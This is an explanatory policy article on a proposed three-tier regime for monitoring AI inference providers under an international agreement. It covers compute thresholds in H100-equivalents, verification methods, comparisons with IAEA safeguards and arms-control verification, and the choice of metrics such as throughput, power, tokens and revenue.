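# Tiered monitoring of AI inference providers: full accounting for the largest, spot checks for the middle, none for the smallest

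## What is monitored, what is declared and what is left alone

Tiered monitoring is a proposed way to check compliance with an international agreement on running AI models. The companies with the most computing capacity would account for everything they do with it. Mid-sized companies would declare their capacity and accept random inspections, and the smallest operators would face no routine checks. No such agreement is in force. The design combines several proposals, most of which deal with training models rather than running them.

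### Training, inference and the chips behind them

To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through a neural network and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. Inference is the computation the finished model does to respond to a question or task. Both use the same specialised chips, most of which the US company Nvidia designs. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after one of Nvidia's products. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets the unit at 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A chip twice as fast counts as 2 H100e, whoever made it.

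An investor may own a chip, a cloud company may operate it, and a start-up may rent it by the hour to serve a model that another firm developed. A tiered regime would put its duties on the operator (the provider, or host), which keeps the logs and controls access. Renting still complicates matters, as US export controls show. Controls on buying chips had left open who could use them. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, and according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the new limits extend to overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

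### Checking on a rival

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. It argues that without verification, states can face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer mutual restraint but neither will hold back while the other may be cheating. Satellites and spies can find large buildings and power lines, but they can't reliably show what the chips inside are computing, so most verification needs the cooperation of the inspected state.

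*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to establish that the declared uses of chips follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres. The second task is harder because it requires proving a negative.

It also matters whether a company is deceiving its own government or the government is taking part in the deception. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial use. None of the twenty rated as adequate against a highly capable state that was running the models itself. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about the medium term. They judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort.

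### A year in each tier

No government has agreed on thresholds for inference. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the upper threshold is 10,000 H100e and the lower one 100.

| Provider's capacity | Duty | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 H100e | Full accounting for what all its chips did over the period | Inspectors test the whole account |
| 100 to 10,000 H100e | Declaration of capacity and use | Spot checks on hosts drawn at random |
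| Below 100 H100e | No duty to declare | No routine check; a challenge inspection if there is a specific suspicion |

The first example is a cloud company with 200,000 H100e at a dozen sites. In January it files a register of its chips by location and serial number. It updates the register every quarter and gives notice before moving hardware. The draft by Scher and colleagues has similar duties, with updates at least every 90 days and 14 days' notice of transfers. The company's chips provide about 1.75 billion chip-hours a year, and it has to account for all of them, including the hours when chips sat idle or broken. Inspectors compare the account with independent evidence such as power readings. Precision matters at this size because a 1% gap in the account would equal 2,000 chips running all year.

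A regional host might have 2,000 H100e in total and rent them to hospitals, game studios and a few AI start-ups. Each January it files a form stating how much capacity it has, where it is, who owns it, who the main customers are and what kind of work they do. If inspectors select one host in ten each year, the firm will probably hear nothing more until the following January. If it is selected, a team arrives at short notice, counts the chips and compares the form with logs and electricity bills. The host must also report during the year if a purchase takes it over the upper threshold.

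A translation agency with a single server of 8 H100e is in the bottom tier, so it files nothing and isn't inspected. The agreement still binds it, so if the parties have banned a model, the agency violates the agreement by running it, just as the cloud company would. Scher and colleagues treat small stocks of chips the same way. Owners may keep them outside declared facilities as long as they don't network them into something larger, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring or use them for prohibited training.

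The agency could still come under monitoring if it bought more servers or if a tip-off led to a challenge inspection. An aggregation rule, which counts separate parts as one when they share an owner, a customer or a workload, might also group it with a dozen sister companies that have one server each, for a total of 13 servers, or 104 H100e.

### Reasons for leaving anyone out

The plainest reason is the cost of inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)

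 rates on-site inspection as feasible now, but also as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Some invented numbers give a feel for the problem. If a team needs a week per site, a hundred teams manage perhaps 4,500 visits a year. They could see each of 1,000 mid-sized hosts four times over. To see 100,000 small operators once would take them more than twenty years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accordingly recommends excluding as much computing as possible at the outset, to save on verification and to spare people who are very unlikely to add to the risk, such as the owner of a personal computer.

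Privacy is a greater concern for inference than for training. Training records describe one developer's project, while chatbot logs contain users' questions, including ones about their health and legal troubles. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy, and that the law on such monitoring lags behind the technology. Among the smallest providers, the operator and the user are often the same person. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and consider it morally undesirable in any case.

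Inspections could also expose commercial and state secrets. An inspector with access to chips may get close to model weights, code or customers' data, a conflict that Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that states may see on-site inspections as intrusive. This is a fairly weak reason for exempting small operators in particular, since the largest companies hold the most valuable secrets. But it does count against inspecting thousands more sites, because every visit is another opportunity for a leak.

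Not everyone would accept the exemption, even for training. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they can, verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

### Why inference is the hard case

Limits on training are attractive because they act before a dangerous model exists, and Scher and colleagues build their treaty on that basis. They concede that governments would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures, once someone has trained a model that could cause catastrophe merely by running or one that can substantially automate AI development.

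In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange updates, so they need fast connections and usually sit close together. Scher and colleagues point out that, with the methods of 2025, slow network cables are enough to restrict a group of chips to inference. Inference works over slow cables because requests are independent, so one user's question doesn't have to wait for the answer to another's.

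Each copy of a model needs only enough chips to hold it. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold the model with some room left for the computation. A hall with 10,000 H100s can run 1,250 copies, and so can 1,250 separate servers, each in its own rented room. Spreading the servers out would probably make them less efficient and harder to maintain, but the rooms would need no fast link between them. This is largely true even for long tasks in which each step depends on the last, since a single copy can work through the whole chain.

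The usual case for ignoring small operators is weaker for inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* excludes computing that can't support a large training run, but a small host can still run inference, only less of it. An exemption for inference therefore has to rest on a judgement about quantity, namely that all the operators below the lower threshold can't together do enough to defeat the purpose of the agreement.

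### Where the design comes from

No single published proposal seems to contain all three tiers, although an obscure one may exist. Scher and colleagues propose something close to the top and bottom tiers: they would monitor clusters above 16 H100e and leave smaller ones alone, with no middle tier of random checks on hosts. Their draft does have three bands for training runs, which would be prohibited, supervised or ignored depending on size, but those bands classify computations, not companies. They also raise the possibility of phasing in monitoring by size, starting with the largest data centres and adding smaller ones weeks later.

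Baker and colleagues cover deployment as well as development, which brings them closer to inference. They consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities, which amounts to a top tier with no lower tiers. The ten methods that Wasil and colleagues reviewed target unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. The middle tier, with its declarations and random visits, draws more on inspection in other fields, such as the chemical industry, than on the AI proposals.

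### Law and diplomacy in late 2026

Existing law offers little basis for monitoring inference because its main thresholds are based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>, and the UK has a looser, non-statutory code with comparable benchmarks. Ansari compared the three and found that none of them covers inference. A company could run a model on ten times as many chips without crossing any of these thresholds.

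The omission also weakens the training thresholds. A developer can make up for a smaller training run by letting the model reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training might need only 10<sup>24</sup> if inference supplies the rest, which would put the model well below the EU's threshold.

There is interest in verifying inference. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, lists a system's uses at inference time, and the size of the computing resources behind them, among the things that verification might cover. On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper on the subject, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that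 the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. The paper is expert work and commits neither government to anything.

The governments have moved more cautiously. At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs. A few days later, US technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls and independent auditors, who are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (The Straits Times, 2026). These auditors would examine how systems behave, not what all of a company's chips were doing.

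When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne reports no inspection arrangements for this. The two leaders next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

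## Deciding how much unmonitored capacity is tolerable

How much computing an agreement can leave unmonitored depends on what it has to prevent. Scher and colleagues want to stop every training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, slightly less than developers used for strong models in mid-2025, so their draft treaty exempts only clusters of up to 16 H100e. Baker and colleagues, who want to oversee frontier models and their mass deployment, would start monitoring at thousands of chips running for months. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100e could perform about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in three months. That is about eight times what the draft treaty allows, but the cluster would be too small for Baker and colleagues' proposal to cover.

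### Total, block and duration

"Unmonitored capacity" can mean all the computing that the regime does not monitor, or the largest unmonitored block that a single actor can direct towards one purpose, whether its chips are in one building or spread across hundreds of rented sites. Duration matters too, because a small block that runs for years can do as much computation as a large one that runs for a week.

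If 25,000 unrelated firms each own one server with 8 H100e, the total is 200,000 H100e, but the largest block under one actor's control is 8. If an intelligence agency secretly controlled all the servers, the total would be the same, but the largest block would be 200,000. A limit on the size of each site constrains neither the total nor the largest block. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that an actor could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP within two years by linking about 130 to 300 sites of 16 H100e, depending on how much memory each site has.

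| What the agreement has to prevent | Quantity that matters most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training of a more capable model | Largest block multiplied by duration | A run needs a certain amount of computation |
| Secret use of AI to automate AI research | Largest block over months or years | Results build on one another within a project |
| A rival's military or economic advantage | Largest block relative to monitored capacity | Advantage is comparative |
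| Fraud or propaganda by many separate operators | Total | The harm adds up even if nobody coordinates it |
| A single catastrophic act, such as a biological attack | The model, more than any amount of capacity | A few servers may be enough |

No practical threshold would be low enough for the last of these aims. If a model can give decisive help with a biological weapon, even one server may be too much to leave unmonitored, and governments would have to control who can obtain the model. Capacity limits are more useful against harms that need a lot of computation.

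### Where the limit of 16 comes from

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a common assumption for training is 50% utilisation. With each H100e rounded to 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision, 16 of them deliver

16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5 = 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second.

At that rate, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes 1.25 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or about four years. A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly the size of the largest in 2025, would take about 2,000 years. Sixteen H100s also have only 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and training needs several times more memory per weight than inference, so such a cluster would struggle to train the largest models even slowly.

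Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume 8-bit precision, at which an H100 works twice as fast. By their figures, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level at which their draft requires approval and monitoring, and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, which the draft prohibits. These times are the right ones for judging the draft because it counts every operation in full, even at low precision.

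A two-year training run can be a barrier even to a patient violator, because chips and methods improve while it is under way, and a run that starts later can overtake it. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and the computation available for a new run, adjusted for better methods, grows at a continuous rate *g* per year. A run that lasts *T* years must start *T* years before the date, with the chips and methods available then. Its effective size is therefore proportional to *T* × e<sup>−*gT*</sup>, which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g* and falls if the run is any longer.

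Parshall applies this rule to a world with a treaty in force, where hardware improves by 6% a year, algorithms by 50% and spending by 3%. Together these give a *g* of about 0.49, so the longest run worth starting is about 740 days. (At today's much faster rates it would be about four and a half months.) In 740 days, 16 H100e at 8-bit precision perform almost exactly 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the exempt cluster can only just reach the prohibited level in that time. A covert operator who can't buy better chips has less to gain by waiting, and if only the algorithms improve, the longest run worth starting rises to about two and a half years.

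Other considerations favoured a number around 16. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident. The difficulty of detecting small clusters was a reason to set the limit higher. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They would still consider lowering the limit to 8 if necessary. They cite as a precedent the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

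The limit protects some rules in the draft better than others. The draft also prohibits post-training, or further training of a finished model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for models that predate the agreement. Sixteen H100e could exceed that threshold in about ten weeks. A violator could therefore improve an old model considerably on exempt hardware, even though training a comparable new one would take years.

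Algorithmic progress would also make a fixed limit less protective over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of the computation needed for a given capability falling by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the limit of 16 H100e would have to fall to about 5 after one year and below 1 after three. This is one reason their draft restricts research as well as chips.

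### Sixteen or sixty-four

A critic of the draft has argued that a limit of 16 H100e is needlessly strict and that 64 would do. The critic starts from the largest training runs of 2025, which used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and had not caused a catastrophe, and assumes that better algorithms could cut the requirement tenfold, to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The critic then sets the limit at the cluster size that would take about 50 years to perform that much computation, which is 64 H100e at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation.

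| Cluster | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 4 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 64 H100e | 1 year | 50 years | 500 years |

All these times halve at 8-bit precision. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what size of training run the agreement must prevent. If it prohibits runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a cluster of 64 chips could complete one in six months to a year, well before the run lost its value. If it only has to stop new models at the scale of the 2025 frontier, even a limit of 64 chips is cautious.

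The weakest part of the case for 64 is the allowance for algorithms. A tenfold improvement takes about two years at the historical trend, and less than six years even at the 50% a year that Parshall assumes under a treaty, so nobody could rely on the allowance for fifty years. The weak point in the case for 16 is the training limit behind it. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and they chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Yet by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Another model of that size adds little danger unless its algorithms are much better, so the choice between 16 and 64 depends largely on how much one trusts the restrictions on research.

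### From chips to agents

For inference, the natural measure of capacity is how many copies of a model can work at once. The following rough estimate uses round numbers for its assumptions. A model with 100 billion active parameters (the weights it uses to produce each token, or short piece of text) needs about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token, because each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition. Utilisation is usually lower in inference than in training. At an assumed 20%, one H100e delivers 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, enough for 1,000 tokens per second. If each agent (a copy of the model working on a task) produces 50 tokens per second, one H100e can run 20 agents.

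An exempt cluster of 16 H100e could then run 320 agents, and 200,000 H100e scattered among small operators could run about 4 million. These are order-of-magnitude estimates. The larger one would fall to 1 million at 5% utilisation, or rise to 40 million for a model with 10 billion active parameters. A lone H100 has too little memory for a model of this size, so the estimate applies to chips in larger servers. Gaming computers could run only smaller models.

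Four million agents would produce about 17 trillion tokens a day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The scattered chips would thus come close to the API's volume at that time. This comparison probably understates their capacity, because commercial totals usually include text that models read, which takes less computation to process than text they write.

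A limit derived from training has almost no effect on this total. If the 200,000 H100e were divided into 12,500 clusters of 16, each cluster would comply with the draft by Scher and colleagues. One cluster would need two years to train a prohibited model, and an unfinished run is of little use. To go faster, the owners would have to link their clusters. For inference, the same clusters could start all 4 million agents on the first day, and each agent would deliver results straight away, so a cluster that shut down after a month would still have produced a month's work.

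The danger from 4 million agents depends partly on who directs them. If they had thousands of independent owners, most of the agents would presumably write software, answer customers or do other paid work. An actor who secretly controlled 1% of the chips would have 40,000 agents for one project, which is more worrying than 4 million spread across many owners. A regime for inference therefore needs to limit how much unmonitored capacity one actor can control across sites, as well as decide how much is tolerable in total.

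### Absolute and relative tolerance

Governments could set their tolerance as a fixed amount of computing or as a share of the world's stock. Scher and colleagues favour the first approach. They argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their proportion, in reply to the objection that new chips will soon far outnumber existing ones and make old hardware hardly worth tracking down. A hidden cluster big enough to train a prohibited model can do so no matter how many chips inspectors monitor elsewhere.

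In Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China keep building AI, but in data centres that each side can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. As a worst case, it assumes that a rival has hidden the remaining 1.5% and is using them to train a military AI. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan tolerates the hidden chips for that long, and the group wants the two countries to have got what they need from the agreement before then.

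The AI Futures Project has also compared this world with one in which governments dismantle most of the chips and the factories that make them. A covert project with 100,000 GPUs (the most common type of AI chip) would matter little in the first world but might matter a great deal in the second. In an invented example, if the first world had 200 million monitored chips, the hidden ones would equal only 0.05% of that number, and their owner would be far behind. If the second world had only a million chips left, the same project would have 10% of them and may be one of the strongest anywhere. Its advantage could also grow over time, since it might keep improving its algorithms while everyone else had stopped.

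The comparison is persuasive when AI is used to compete, as in military planning or economic growth. It is less persuasive when attack is easier than defence. Scher and colleagues expect AI to make some technologies that favour attack available, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Being outnumbered two thousand to one wouldn't stop a small group from releasing a pathogen, although the monitored systems might help others detect it or develop a vaccine.

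A large stock of monitored chips also carries a risk, because a government could leave the agreement and put its chips to prohibited uses. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping chips in existence shortens the time such a breakout would take. If governments had decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Dismantling guards against open withdrawal but makes every hidden chip more valuable, at least until the hidden chips wear out. An agreement meant to preserve a balance of power and prevent catastrophic attacks would need a limit for each aim, and the stricter limit would determine how much capacity could go unmonitored.

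The limits of detection set a minimum for either kind. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that inspectors could not fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, although it considers the larger size difficult to conceal. It estimates from production records that about a million of the 20.2 million chips made so far might remain unaccounted for, which is 5%, more than three times the share in Plan A. A government that could not tolerate a rival having a hidden 10,000 H100e should not expect inspections alone to give it enough assurance.

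### What the tail can run

The model that the 4 million agents run limits how much harm they can do. Operators in the tail can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December. The gap looks wider on other measures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measures the lag in cyber capabilities, which bear more directly on misuse.

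These lags undercut an assumption behind the draft treaty. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that inference with existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much, which made monitoring easier. By September 2026, Mozilla reported closed models that could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, with open models reaching the same level about four months later. An agreement signed now would have to account for agents in the tail that can do a day's work without help.

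How capable the tail's models become would depend on the rules for publishing weights. If companies may go on publishing, the tail will stay a few months behind the largest providers. If the agreement freezes the frontier but allows publication, the tail could catch up within a year. A ban on new releases would leave it with the models people have already downloaded, plus any improvements from better software and small amounts of post-training. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. A ban looks unlikely for now in the United States, since Mozilla says Washington debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

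Theft could close the gap much faster. The weights of a frontier model might take up about a terabyte, and a single stolen copy could be duplicated for every operator that has enough memory to run the model. The size of the tail that a regime can tolerate therefore depends partly on security at the largest providers. Plan A makes the network links leaving its data centres so slow that copying the weights over them would take decades, and it has guards search people for USB drives on the way in and out. Without such precautions, it would be prudent to set the tolerance on the assumption that the tail can run the best model in existence.

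### The IAEA's significant quantity

Nuclear inspectors have long had to decide how much missing material is too much. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them, uses a benchmark called the significant quantity. This is roughly enough to make a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the accounting system around this benchmark, in which states declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material and inspectors regularly check the declarations through measurement and surveillance.

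The compute needed to reach a training limit is a fairly close counterpart to the significant quantity. With a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, it is about 32 chip-years, or 32 H100e running for a year at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation. The cloud company with 200,000 H100e in the earlier example could supply that in less than an hour and a half, so inspectors would need extremely precise accounts to notice the loss. With a limit of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the quantity rises to about 16,000 chip-years, or 8% of the company's annual capacity, which would be much easier to spot.

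However, physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs within fairly narrow limits, whereas the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. If it fell threefold each year, 32 chip-years would shrink to little more than one within three years. Chips can also be reused. Eight kilograms of stolen plutonium make about one bomb, but 32 hidden H100e can supply another significant quantity every year until they fail. Plutonium and uranium are also rare and emit radiation, which, as Baker notes, makes them unusually easy to track, while computation leaves behind no material to weigh.

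The analogy is weaker still for inference, which has no critical mass. Half a significant quantity of plutonium is too little for a bomb, whereas an operator with half as many chips can still run half as many agents. Governments could define a significant number of agents, but an operator just below that threshold could do nearly as much harm as one just above it.

The IAEA's record also shows the risk of relying on accounts of declared material. Its earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, governments strengthened the system considerably, and Baker found no known major failures in the stronger version. A tiered regime for inference would deliberately start with a similar gap, because it would leave the smallest providers unmonitored.

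### Effective verification

A different standard, effective verification, comes from American debates over arms treaties with the Soviet Union. Verification is effective if a country can detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator the benefit. The time to detect such a violation plus the time to respond must be shorter than the time the violator needs to benefit from it. This standard tolerates undetected small violations, so it suits a regime that leaves small operators unmonitored. Speed also matters for deterrence. Baker argues that states will be more tempted to cheat if they can't catch others quickly and reliably, if only to pre-empt them.

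The standard gives usable answers for training. A cluster of 16 H100e needs two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so an annual check has a fair chance of coming in time. The same run takes a week with 1,600 H100e and little more than a day with 10,000. Nobody could organise an inspection and a diplomatic response that quickly, so inspectors would have to find clusters of that size before the run began. Runs that use more compute leave more time. Parshall calculates that a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take two years on about 20,000 H100s, and treats those two years as the time available to discover it.

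Inference produces useful work from the first day, so there is no completion date by which a violation must be detected. The parties could instead decide how much work a violator may get done before someone intervenes. One H100e running 20 agents provides 20 agent-years of work per year. If the limit is *A* agent-years, and detection and response together take *D* years, the largest tolerable unmonitored block is *A* / (20 × *D*) H100e. With a limit of 1,000 agent-years, that is 100 H100e if the delay is six months and 25 if it is two years. Faster detection would therefore allow a regime to leave larger operators unmonitored. For an attack that takes only a few agent-years, however, the formula gives a block smaller than one server.

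The standard also assumes that a response can undo the violation. If a country builds forbidden missiles, its rival can build some too or press for their destruction. Police can seize an AI provider's servers, but a software vulnerability, a weapon design or a better training algorithm may already have been copied elsewhere. The violator also may not be a state. The parties to arms treaties are governments that can threaten each other with sanctions or a build-up, but a start-up or criminal group among the smallest providers would have to be dealt with by its own government, which might be slow to act or secretly involved.

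Finally, someone has to decide how much unmonitored capacity is militarily significant. Cold War negotiators could count missiles and draw on decades of military planning to judge how many would upset the balance. Governments have no comparable experience with AI agents, and the agent-year budget would need revising whenever the unmonitored providers obtained a better model.

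## Choosing what to measure and where to set the thresholds

Inspectors can't see agents or FLOP, so governments have to express their tolerance as a quantity that a provider can report and an outsider can check. They could use the speed or memory of the provider's chips, the electricity the chips draw, the tokens the provider serves or the revenue it earns.

| Quantity | How well it tracks inference capacity | How inspectors would check it | How fast a threshold dates |
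|---|---|---|---|
| Chip throughput (H100e) | Fairly well, but ignores memory and network limits | Count chips and look up their specifications | Moderately |
| Memory size and bandwidth | Well for writing long answers, less well for reading prompts | The same count | Moderately |
| Electrical power | Poorly across generations of chip | Meter readings, mainly at large sites | Fast |
| Tokens served | Poorly, because it measures use | The operator's own logs | Fast |
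| Revenue | Poorly, because it omits internal use | Audited accounts | Fast |

### Throughput and memory

*AI Chip Owners*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, bases its H100e figures on 8-bit operations, whereas Scher and colleagues define the unit using 16-bit operations. Epoch AI cautions that the conversion is most accurate for training, because arithmetic is usually the bottleneck there.

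*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models how arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency constrain the speed and cost of inference. A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token it has to fetch the model's weights and the stored results for the text so far, so its arithmetic units spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

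Two chips can therefore differ in arithmetic speed and still perform similarly at inference. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips can do 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than a rack of GB200s and has about 50% more memory. But both racks fetch data at 576 terabytes per second, so the GB300's faster arithmetic helps little when bandwidth is the limit.

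In November 2026, Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* introduced an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Li applied it to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for agentic work had grown 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The average H100e could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier, and a threshold fixed in H100e would have become more permissive by the same factor.

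### Power, tokens and revenue

Electricity readings are useful because they can come from the grid operator rather than the provider. Epoch AI estimates that each megawatt supplied to computing equipment at the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, supports about 864 H100e. The ratio depends heavily on the hardware. Figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) imply about 690 H100e per megawatt for H100s and 1,200 for the newer GB200s. Cooling and other overheads can add 10% to 70% to the computing equipment's power, so a threshold would also have to specify whether it counts total power or only the power used by the computing equipment.

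Power thresholds also become outdated quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in chip performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. The gain can be much larger for agentic work. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that in Nvidia's own tests its latest racks handled up to 30 times as much of this work per megawatt as GB300 racks. This is a vendor's best case, but even a third of that gain would make a limit in megawatts obsolete within one generation of hardware. *Mechanisms* also cites a 2024 estimate that over 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI, so many sites above a power threshold would have no AI chips to inspect.

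Counting tokens measures what the chips produce, but idle chips would count as nothing. The total also depends on the length of the prompts. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second in response to prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if the same model were given prompts of 128,000 tokens. The total also changes if prompt tokens are counted. Google has said that it serves 1.2 billion tokens a second, which probably includes prompt tokens. If so, and if prompts are eight times as long as answers, its models generate only about 130 million tokens a second.

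Accountants already audit revenue, but it would miss a secret military project, which has none, and the large share of capacity that even commercial developers use internally. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of that went on serving customers. Companies also count revenue differently. Until 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue when Microsoft sold access to its models, while Anthropic books all of the revenue from similar sales by its cloud partners. The same amount of inference could therefore look five times as large at one company as at the other.

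Throughput is the best main unit of the five because inspectors can determine it by counting hardware, and it doesn't depend on what the provider chooses to run. Memory bandwidth could be a second trigger: a provider would cross the threshold if either its throughput or its bandwidth exceeded that of a given number of H100s. Inspectors would use power readings as a cross-check at large sites.

Every provider would have to use the same table to convert hours on different chips into a single unit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies add up their chip hours in such a unit and publish the ratios they used. Publication may be enough when a company is reporting how it divides its computing between research and customers. It isn't enough for a threshold, because a company that picked its own ratios could pick ones that kept it in a lower tier.

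### The American cluster threshold

The United States briefly had a reporting threshold based on throughput. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and large computing clusters. The cluster rule covered machines in a single data centre with fast links between them and a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training AI. The order didn't say at what precision to count the operations. Reaching that maximum takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision but about 50,500 at 8-bit, so a cluster between those sizes could be above or below the threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

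*Mechanisms*, published while the order was still in force, argued that the order's threshold for data centres was probably too high for tracking compute and that inspections should back up the reports. For inference, a more basic flaw is that the threshold applied to each cluster separately. A company could have 800,000 H100s in twenty separate clusters of 40,000, and none of the clusters would come near the threshold at 16-bit precision. Inference needs no fast link between sites, so a tiered regime would have to count all the chips that a provider and its affiliates operate, wherever they are.

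### Owners, operators and renters

In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, from xAI, an AI developer that is now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the deal. A regime would attribute the chips to SpaceX if it counted by owner and to Anthropic if it counted by renter.

Such deals are normal. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity from cloud companies, so thresholds based on ownership could put two of the world's largest AI developers in the unmonitored bottom tier. Legal ownership can also be hard to establish. Epoch AI notes that outside investors own part of some data centres, often through a joint venture or a company set up for the purpose, and that chips can serve as collateral for loans.

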